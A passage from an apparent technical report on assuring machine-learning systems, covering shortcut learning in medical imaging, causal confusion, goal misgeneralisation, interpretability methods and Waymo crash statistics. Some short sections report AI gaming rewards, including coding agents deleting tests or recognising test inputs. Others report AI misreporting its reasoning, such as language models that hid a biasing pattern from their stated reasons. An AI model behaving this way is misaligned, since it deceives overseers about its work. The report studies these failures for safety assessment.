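Recent work treats seeds as a measurement problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds seed variation to the statistics used to compare medical imaging models, which raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports retraining a language model, changing only the seed. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between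 training runs was roughly twice that. A five-point gain after a change to the training recipe might therefore be due to the seed.

A test result for a frozen network holds for that network, whatever other seeds would have produced. But retraining on nearly the same data can leave accuracy unchanged while changing how the network handles images from an unfamiliar camera, so the tests that developers rerun after each update need to include unfamiliar conditions.

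### Marks of the hospital

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the developers did not want the model to use. In 2020 many research groups published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the networks had learned shortcuts from their training data. A typical collection combined 112,120 images without the disease, all from one American hospital, with 408 positive images gathered from scientific papers and websites. Any difference between the two sources, even in cropping or lettering, therefore perfectly separated the images with COVID-19 from those without it.

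DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way and tested them on images from a region of Spain, where the networks lost half their predictive performance. They checked some less troubling explanations for the drop, but simpler networks lost as much, and the gap remained when they counted as positive only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

Radiographers put a small marker on each X-ray to show left or right, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers moved a marker from a COVID-positive image to a negative one, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so editing alone did not explain the change. This control provides convincing evidence that the networks used the markers, which a comparison between hospitals could not have shown.

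DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a network at a new hospital may not expose a shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital, and if more men than women have the disease at both the training hospital and the new one, that shortcut will work at both. Collecting positive and negative images from the same region didn't solve the problem either. Networks trained on these images, which came from Spain, did well on held-out Spanish images and badly on the original collection.

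Shortcuts can fail where a diagnosis would be most useful. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a patient whose X-ray shows a drain already has a diagnosis. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), earlier researchers found that a network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

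Newer models have the same problem. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a tool that makes realistic changes to real X-rays, a more flexible version of swapping markers. Its results suggest that state-of-the-art networks trained to report many diseases at once may still use shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, tested six leading general-purpose models on medical benchmarks. The models often answered questions about an image correctly even after the researchers removed it. This is partly a fault in the benchmarks, since a model that can guess without the image may still use it when it is available, but a high score on such questions is poor evidence that the model does so.

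Careful data collection helps to avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for particular shortcuts, such as image sharpness. If a sharpness detector can separate positive from negative images, a diagnostic network could also learn to use sharpness to separate them. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that nobody built a detector for.

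Developers can also try to remove the misleading signal from a model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment on UNI, a large network for images of tissue. Filtering its internal features cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, not far above guessing, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the diagnostic performance evidently did not depend on the hospital signal. The review cautions that a network can carry information about the hospital without using it, so a high AUC for identifying the hospital before filtering does not prove the network used a shortcut.

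Another remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that contradict the shortcut. Waterbirds, a standard test, contains pictures of water birds and land birds, mostly on matching backgrounds. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) finds the exceptions without anyone labelling them, by slightly altering every training image and noting which of the model's answers change. Rebalancing the data with these examples raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, close to the 85.8 per cent possible when the exceptions are labelled. However, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), training two vision-language models on more kinds of misleading image lowered their accuracy on ordinary images, though it improved their accuracy on kinds of misleading image they had not seen.

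### Copying the brake light

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy the recorded actions of an expert. Giving the policy more information can make it perform worse, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They imagine two identical networks learning to brake from recordings of a human driver. One receives a view of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard covered. Both networks fit the recordings well, but the one that receives the dashboard view drives badly because it learns to brake when the light is on.

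Suppose a ten-minute recording has ten images a second, and the driver brakes ten times. "Brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first image of each braking and the first image after it, which makes 20 mistakes in 6,000 images, so the policy matches the driver 99.7 per cent of the time. In the car, though, the light comes on only when the network brakes, so a network with this policy never starts braking. A network that braked in response to pedestrians might well match the recordings less often, since drivers do not always react equally fast.

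This is causal confusion, mistaking something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. To produce it on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the player's previous action to the inputs in several simple control tasks and games. In the game Pong, the policy with this addition predicted the expert's moves better and played worse. They also point to an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*:

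| Policy | Prediction error on held-out driving | Distance driven | Human interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The policy that predicted worse drove better on all three measures, although the collision counts varied a lot between runs. The experiment did not isolate the reason, so it is weaker evidence of causal confusion than the Pong result. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a widespread form of causal confusion in which the policy repeats the previous action, which it can infer from past observations.

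Recordings alone are generally not enough to identify which inputs are causes, so the proposed solutions involve some intervention. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any of the $2^n$ subsets of its $n$ inputs. They then either ask the expert what to do in situations where the resulting policies disagree, or let the policies act and see which earns the most reward. The first option took far fewer questions than the standard method of consulting an expert. The second would put bad policies in control of a car, which is acceptable only in a simulator or on a closed track. The researchers also added the misleading inputs themselves, and real ones are harder to isolate.

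In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which each demonstration starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the policy. Their method requires neither the expert's answers nor a reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input the expert relies on. They demonstrated it on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole and moving a robot arm.

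Causal confusion in driving has no settled solution, and *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes it as a persistent challenge. The paper lists several remedies, including randomly withholding the car's past motion during training and training by reinforcement learning in reconstructed streets. Gao and colleagues' large improvement in turns also relied on intervention, since they let the model drive in a simulator and corrected it there.

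### Right skills, wrong target

Reinforcement learning lets the agent act for itself during training but can still leave the agent's target undetermined. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The levels were different every time, so the agent could not memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the far right. Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward.

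The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. "Goal" here describes behaviour that looks like that of an agent trained to reach the right-hand end, without implying anything about what the agent wants. The distinction matters for safety because a machine that has lost its skills often just stops, while one that keeps them can go on acting effectively towards the wrong outcome.

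The obvious remedy is to vary the training, and in CoinRun even a little variation helped. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Other tasks needed more variation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. Ordinary training failed until the cheese was somewhere else in about 10 per cent of the mazes.

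They also explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. If a share $\alpha$ of training mazes has the cheese elsewhere, and the reward in each lies between 0 and 1, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training never finds the perfect policy. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at the corner policy. Their alternative is to choose training mazes by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward:

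$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$. The corner policy has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't, so a program that searches for high regret keeps producing the mazes that expose the mistake. All the regret-based methods worked in the cheese task when exceptions made up only 1 per cent of mazes. The best of them worked in all three tasks, even with one exception in 100,000 mazes.

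That version had an unrealistic advantage because it solved each maze to calculate the best achievable reward exactly. The same method did worse than ordinary training in a more complicated task with keys and chests when it used a practical estimate instead. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the exceptions and a reward that is correct in them.

Earlier training can also affect which goals an agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, most of them in two stages with different objects. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 different pairs. In about 90 per cent of cases, one score per object was enough to predict which of the two an agent would reach more often. Features that mattered in the first stage still attracted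 the agents after the second. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time. A general rule about which feature has more influence therefore looks unlikely, and Brown and Young call their mazes a toy setting.

### Maximising the wrong measure

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but in reward hacking the reward itself is flawed, and the agent earns a lot of it without doing what the designers intended. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied a simulated motorway in which the agent controls a car joining from a slip road. The designers want short journeys for everyone but reward high average speed, which seems nearly equivalent.

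Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 20 metres per second while the agent's car waits on the slip road. The average speed of the 20 cars is 19 metres per second. If the agent's car joins and everyone slows to 18, the average falls to 18. An agent rewarded for average speed therefore does best by never joining, although its passengers never arrive. In the experiment, small networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks earned more reward by stopping the car, which raised both the average speed and the average journey time.

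The change was abrupt, so tests of a smaller network would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. The intended reward dropped with five of them, and four cases showed a sudden shift of this kind. Not all of these would be safety failures. In one, an agent giving insulin minimised the patient's health risk but scored badly because the researchers judged it on cost.

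Average speed is not a foolish choice of reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that it goes with short journeys as long as people drive normally, and that the correlation breaks down once an agent optimises it. They therefore penalise the agent for straying from a base policy, such as a model of human driving:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

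$J(\pi, \tilde R)$ is the flawed reward that policy $\pi$ earns, $\mu$ is how often each combination of situation and action occurs, $\chi^2$ measures how much these frequencies differ between the two policies, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Human drivers rarely stop permanently on a slip road, so a policy that does so receives a large penalty. Adding the penalty improved the intended reward in every environment tested, including traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing.

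Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the agent against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the flawed one. On the same tasks, their agents did better in the worst case than agents trained by the earlier method, and about as well on the intended reward. Part of the gain came from estimating the difference between policies more carefully, which also improved the earlier method. Both methods depend on how strongly the flawed reward correlates with the intended one, but designers who could measure that correlation could train on the intended reward instead. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

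Reward hacking is now also a concern for developers of coding agents, which are typically rewarded for passing hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known tricks, such as deleting the tests or writing code that recognises the test inputs, and investigates agents that look for the finished solution in their working copy of the project. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that outsiders can't isolate the effect of the reward in the leading models because companies keep their training recipes private. For that paper, researchers trained smaller open models instead.

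### Stress tests as requirements

D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down the behaviour that ordinary accuracy fails to guarantee, as a contract that a specially designed test can prove broken. They describe three kinds of stress test, which for the braking network might become these requirements:

- The network detects at least 99 per cent of wheelchair users at night, counted separately from everyone else.
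- It meets the same target on images from a type of camera that was not used in training.
- If someone edits the stripes out of a picture of a person on a zebra crossing, the score stays above 0.5.

The last of these is the most informative about shortcuts because only the stripes change. All three work only for weaknesses that somebody has thought of, so a network can pass the stripes test and still depend on streetlights. Once developers train on the edited pictures, they need a fresh set for testing.

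Given such tests, developers could train many equally accurate networks and keep the one that does best. This is worth doing when the average score is already acceptable and the spread is wide. The 50 classifiers averaged 19.7 per cent on pixelated images, and if their scores followed a bell curve, the best would be about 5 points higher, which is still useless. Scores on different kinds of damage were only weakly related, so a network chosen for one kind may be average on another.

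Choosing a network by ordinary validation accuracy can favour one that relies on shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, which makes such a network look better than it is. Some methods try to predict performance in new conditions without labelled examples from those conditions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail where misleading correlations are strong, which is where developers would most want to use them, so someone still has to collect and label examples of such cases.

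### From the laboratory to the product

The medical studies are closest to real products. D'Amour and colleagues used systems intended for clinics, so underspecification clearly also occurs outside toy problems. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt published research models whose training data were close to the worst imaginable. Those models lost half their performance, which should not be taken as typical of approved devices, and how deployed models perform in hospitals is a separate question. CoinRun is less like a real product because its designers made sure that training could not distinguish the coin from the end of the level. A competent company would vary the coin's position, so the worry for products is a coincidence in the data that nobody has noticed.

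These experiments therefore show that certain failures are possible, and often why they happen, but not how frequently they occur in service. They also leave out other parts of the car that may compensate. If the camera network relies on the stripes of a zebra crossing to recognise pedestrians, the radar may still detect someone crossing elsewhere. The Safety Critical Systems Club sets an objective that the surrounding architecture should tolerate inputs inconsistent with the training data. This limits the harm from shortcuts even if some have not been found.

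In practice, only the manufacturer can retrain a finished product with new seeds, because this requires the training data, the code and a lot of computing. Changing the scene requires much less. A regulator with a test track, a dummy pedestrian and a way to cover the stripes could find out whether a car brakes equally well with and without the stripes.

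## Inspection of how a model reaches its outputs

Covering the stripes of a zebra crossing shows whether a car's algorithm depends on them, but a tester must first suspect that it does. One way to find features worth testing is to inspect the model itself or the reasons it writes out. The Safety Critical Systems Club makes explainable behaviour one of its assurance objectives because a learned algorithm has no chain of requirements linking its parts to a purpose. Explaining why a network's arithmetic leads to good decisions is much harder than following the arithmetic.

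The club distinguishes explaining a single output from explaining behaviour in general. It warns that explaining even a large number of individual outputs does not explain general behaviour, because networks are non-linear. A network may respond to the person in 1,000 explained images and to the stripes in the next one. Single explanations are still useful for purposes such as accident analysis and, according to guidance from the University of York, can help developers correct errors and improve performance. They can also have side effects. In the club's hypothetical example, a diagnostic system reads doctors' notes. If doctors learned that the word "unusual" tends to trigger a particular decision, they might write differently, which would cause a distribution shift.

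### Maps of what mattered

Feature attribution methods give each part of an input a number for its influence on one output. The simplest calculates a gradient:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $S$ is the network's score. For every pixel, the gradient measures how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. A saliency map displays these numbers as a picture. If the bright area covers the stripes and not the person, the engineers have reason to suspect that the score depends on the stripes.

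A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network around one input. Engineers blank out parts of the image in various combinations, record the network's score each time, and fit a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. They can mislead, as two invented pedestrian detectors show:

| What remains in the picture | Score from network A | Score from network B |
|---|---|---|
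| Person and stripes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Person only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Stripes only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For both networks, the best-fitting weighted sum gives the person and the stripes a weight of 0.4 each. Yet network A detects people anywhere and also brakes at empty crossings, while network B misses everyone who is not on a crossing. A weighted sum cannot represent "either" or "both", so the two fits differ only in a constant that belongs to neither feature. Gradients can also make both features look unimportant in network A, because fading either one slightly may change nothing while the other is visible.

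For years people judged saliency maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two better tests. One replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change. The other shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. That network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

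Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which calculates a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomisation scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer. But the method multiplies its result by the image, so the outline of a bird was still visible, and someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for an explanation.

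*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images built so that the relevant object was known. A failure is therefore a reason to distrust a method on a particular task more than a reason to reject it altogether. A pass shows only that the map depends on the network's parameters, not that the map is right. An assessor can reasonably accept a map as grounds for an experiment, such as the swapping of X-ray markers that exposed the shortcut in COVID-19 detection. A map that does not highlight a feature, such as stripes, is poor evidence that the network ignores it.

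### Copying a network into a decision tree

Maps leave the network as it was. Policy extraction produces a second, simpler controller that imitates it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER, which turns a policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the gap under 30 metres?" that ends in an action. It works as follows:

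1. Train a neural network by reinforcement learning. Besides choosing actions, it must supply an estimate of the future reward that would follow each one.
2. Let the network act, and record each situation with the action it chose.
3. Fit a decision tree to a sample of these records, picking situations more often when a bad action would be costly.
4. Let the tree act. Record the situations it gets into, along with what the network would have done there.
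5. Add these records to the old ones, fit a new tree, and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 3 is

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward if the network stays in control from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the future reward if action $a$ comes first. On an empty road the two are close. Five metres from a pedestrian they are far apart, so the tree gets more practice there. Step 4 deals with the closed-loop problem, since the tree learns from situations that its own mistakes produce.

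For the game Pong, VIPER produced a decision tree with 769 nodes that got a perfect score. An older method without VIPER's weighting needed 7,967 nodes to get the same score. Checking the tree's local robustness took under 3 seconds per situation. On a neural network for the same game, Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for each of four situations and timed out after an hour on a fifth situation.

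Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified Pong in which the opponent is a wall. It played perfectly in trials, but a solver found a losing position. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, then proved in under 5 seconds that the repaired tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves faster than a minimum vertical speed.

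The original network did not lose from that position, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it lost from others. Because the tree and the network are different controllers, a proof about one does not carry over to the other. An assessor can accept the proof if the manufacturer installs the tree, but the proof does not cover a product that runs the network and uses the tree only to explain it.

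Large decision trees are hard to understand as a whole. Anyone can trace a single action by VIPER's 769-node Pong tree, because no decision takes more than 16 comparisons. But the tree has 385 possible endpoints, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through VIPER's deep trees by hand. A tree's inputs must also be meaningful to people. The Pong tree received positions and speeds that another program had extracted from the screen. A tree that tested individual pixels would be no easier to understand than a network, so VIPER could replace a braking controller but not the pedestrian detector that supplies the controller's inputs.

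### An algorithm recovered from the weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedure a network has learned by studying its parameters and internal values. One of the most complete successes is in Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network learned to answer the rest almost perfectly.

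They found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds angles:

1. It turns each number $a$ into the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number.
2. It combines the two inputs through the identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and a matching one for the sine.
3. For every candidate answer $c$ it computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
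4. It does this for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

With a single value of $k$, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 with $k = 14$, but −0.99 with $k = 35$. If all five values of $k$ counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in its main layer with formulas, and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced its loss by 70 per cent, so the parts of the scores that the explanation left out had been slightly harmful. They also tracked the algorithm during training and found that it formed gradually over about 8,000 passes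 through the data. Performance on the test pairs barely changed during that period, so tests alone would have missed the algorithm's formation.

The example is a weak one for assurance because all 12,769 pairs can be tested. An explanation is most valuable when there are too many inputs to test, but the method is also hardest to apply in those cases. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models solve harder tasks with more and larger circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a behaviour.

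### Similar networks, rival explanations

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, altered the design slightly by fixing the network's attention, the part that lets a transformer vary how much it draws on each input. They concluded that the altered networks use a different procedure. Instead of adding angles, these average the two points on the circle and look at where the midpoint falls. The score for each candidate becomes

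$$\left|\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right| \cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor creates a blind spot for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A network of this kind compensates by using several circles. Its accuracy fell to 33 per cent when the researchers left it only one circle, and was 91 per cent with three. Two networks with equally good scores may have different weak inputs, and knowing the procedure a network uses helps a tester see where to look for them.

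Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the difference in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of the original trained networks and studied all the neurons of one frequency together. The two networks formed nearly identical shapes, and both matched the averaging procedure. Specialists have therefore disagreed about whether two tiny networks use the same procedure, even though every parameter is public. The choice of analysis tool can also hide a procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication had looked disorderly only because analysts used a mathematical transform suited to addition.

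Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether a correct explanation has to be unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could test every part of it as a stand-alone network. They found 85 parts that each reproduced XOR perfectly and an average of 536 ways to read each part as a set of logic gates, which gives more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number but did not make the explanation unique.

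Méloux and colleagues suggest that having more than one explanation of a model may not matter if an explanation predicts behaviour and lets people control it. It does matter for a safety case when the explanations agree on every tested input but disagree on others. For example, "it detects people" and "it detects stripes" might both fit every test but predict different behaviour elsewhere.

The problem also affects documents that companies may have to file. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the general logic of their algorithms. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) simulated analysts who study one model with the same software but choose different settings, all taken from published work. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Of the combinations of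 settings, 7,561 produced an explanation, and two chosen at random led to different official statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common placed it mainly in the late layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that look different but do interchangeable work, which would make such differences less worrying. Mahale checked for this and found that the circuits in the experiment were not interchangeable. The experiment covered only one model and one task, so the 73 per cent figure may not apply to others.

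Narrower claims about a model's mechanism hold up better. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested statements such as "some set of at most three components carries the answer". They copied those components' internal values from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed to match. Finding a rival circuit does not refute such a claim, because the claim is only that at least one set works. The researchers registered 223 claims about seven language models in advance, some of them about the mechanism that makes a model refuse requests, and certified 220 with a fixed limit on the chance of error. An assessor could accept such a certificate as evidence for the stated claim, but not as evidence that no other part of the network can produce the same output. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026),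 alternative groups of neurons are more common when a language model is unsure of its answer. If driving models are similar, it will be hardest to settle on one explanation in the borderline cases that matter most for safety.

### Reasons in the model's own words

Some driving and robot models, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo from the turning tests, can output written reasons along with their planned movements. A sentence such as "braking because a pedestrian is stepping out" is far easier to read than a map of neurons. But the model generates the sentence as another output, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the braking.

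Engineers can test the link between the stated reason and the car's action by editing the image or the text. If they remove the pedestrian and the car still brakes, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If they change the text to "the road is clear" before the model plans its path, and the path stays the same, the text had no influence on it. Running these tests on a random sample of decisions also partly addresses the club's warning about individual cases. By the zero-failure rule, 300 decisions without a mismatch would support the claim that at most 1 per cent of stated reasons fail the test. That claim describes the model's general behaviour statistically but does not explain it, and it holds only for the conditions the sample came from.

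Editing works less well for influences that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when (A) was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Training could make such omissions more common. If a car maker penalises a model whenever its written reasons mention following the car ahead through a junction without checking the traffic lights, the model can avoid the penalty by checking the lights or by not mentioning that it didn't check them. Someone who reads only the text cannot tell which it did. Rewarding reassuring explanations would create a similar incentive.

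An assessor has good reason to investigate when a model's written reasoning mentions a problem, but should treat reasoning that mentions none as only weak evidence of safety. That evidence is weaker still if training rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, so the manufacturer should have to disclose whether this happened.

### Whether to use opaque models at all

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin considers much of this effort misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that an explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one decision in ten. Rudin also argues that a model doesn't usually have to be opaque to be accurate, at least when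 its inputs are meaningful quantities such as a patient's age or blood pressure. When many different models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. The experiments on random seeds give this some support, since they show that many different networks can reach the same score.

The Safety Critical Systems Club is less optimistic and sees a general tension between explainability and performance. It says simple algorithms may not be adequate alone and suggests combining several. VIPER's results fall between these positions. A three-node tree balanced a pole on a cart as well as the network did. For a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read, and still earned 4 per cent less reward than the network.

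Rudin treats images as the difficult case and points to classifiers that compare parts of a picture with examples from the training data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a classifier that produces its own saliency maps, which change a great deal when the researchers randomise its parameters. Both designs show which parts of an image a model used, or what it compared, but a network still computes the features, and nobody can read those like a rule. If a readable detector missed 3 per cent of pedestrians and an opaque one 1 per cent, choosing the readable one for its transparency would be hard to defend.

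Readable models can also be wrong. The tree for simplified Pong had only 31 nodes, but it took a solver to find the position in which the tree lost. Much of the practical benefit of a simple model is that engineers can verify it, whether or not anyone reads it. This favours Rudin's approach for the part of a car that uses distance and speed to decide when to brake. A manufacturer that installs a large network there should have to show what it gains by doing so. The pedestrian detector will probably remain opaque for now, and its assessor will have to rely mainly on tests and experiments, using maps and recovered circuits to help choose which ones to run.

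## Statistics from systems in service

Service records show how a system performs in the conditions it actually meets, so engineers don't have to guess those conditions as they do when they build a test set. Pedestrians, rain and careless drivers appear at their real frequencies and in combinations that nobody thought to list. The records also cover the whole system in closed loop, including its hardware and the people who assist it. But failures in service can hurt people, and the worst kinds are so rare that evidence about them builds up slowly. The conditions are also uncontrolled, so if one company's cars crash less than other cars, the reason may be better software or easier roads.

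### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recount in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the starting point was the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as an independent trial, the zero-failure rule gives

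$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill three people on average in that time.

The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million. RAND also found that if the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that they were safer at all. Over that distance, about 54 deaths would be expected with human drivers and about 43 with the cars, and a difference of 11 is roughly the smallest that would rarely arise by chance.

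The calculation also assumes that the cars, their software and the roads stay the same for all twelve years, which is doubtful. This is one reason researchers look first at injuries, which are far more common than deaths.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

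| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes / expected crashes | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 / 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 / 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 / 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The Poisson intervals are based on those counts and are slightly too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the human benchmark.

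Waymo built its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile. Because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, Waymo also raised the any-injury benchmark. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo made no such correction for the other two outcomes, so any unreported human crashes there make its reductions look smaller than they are.

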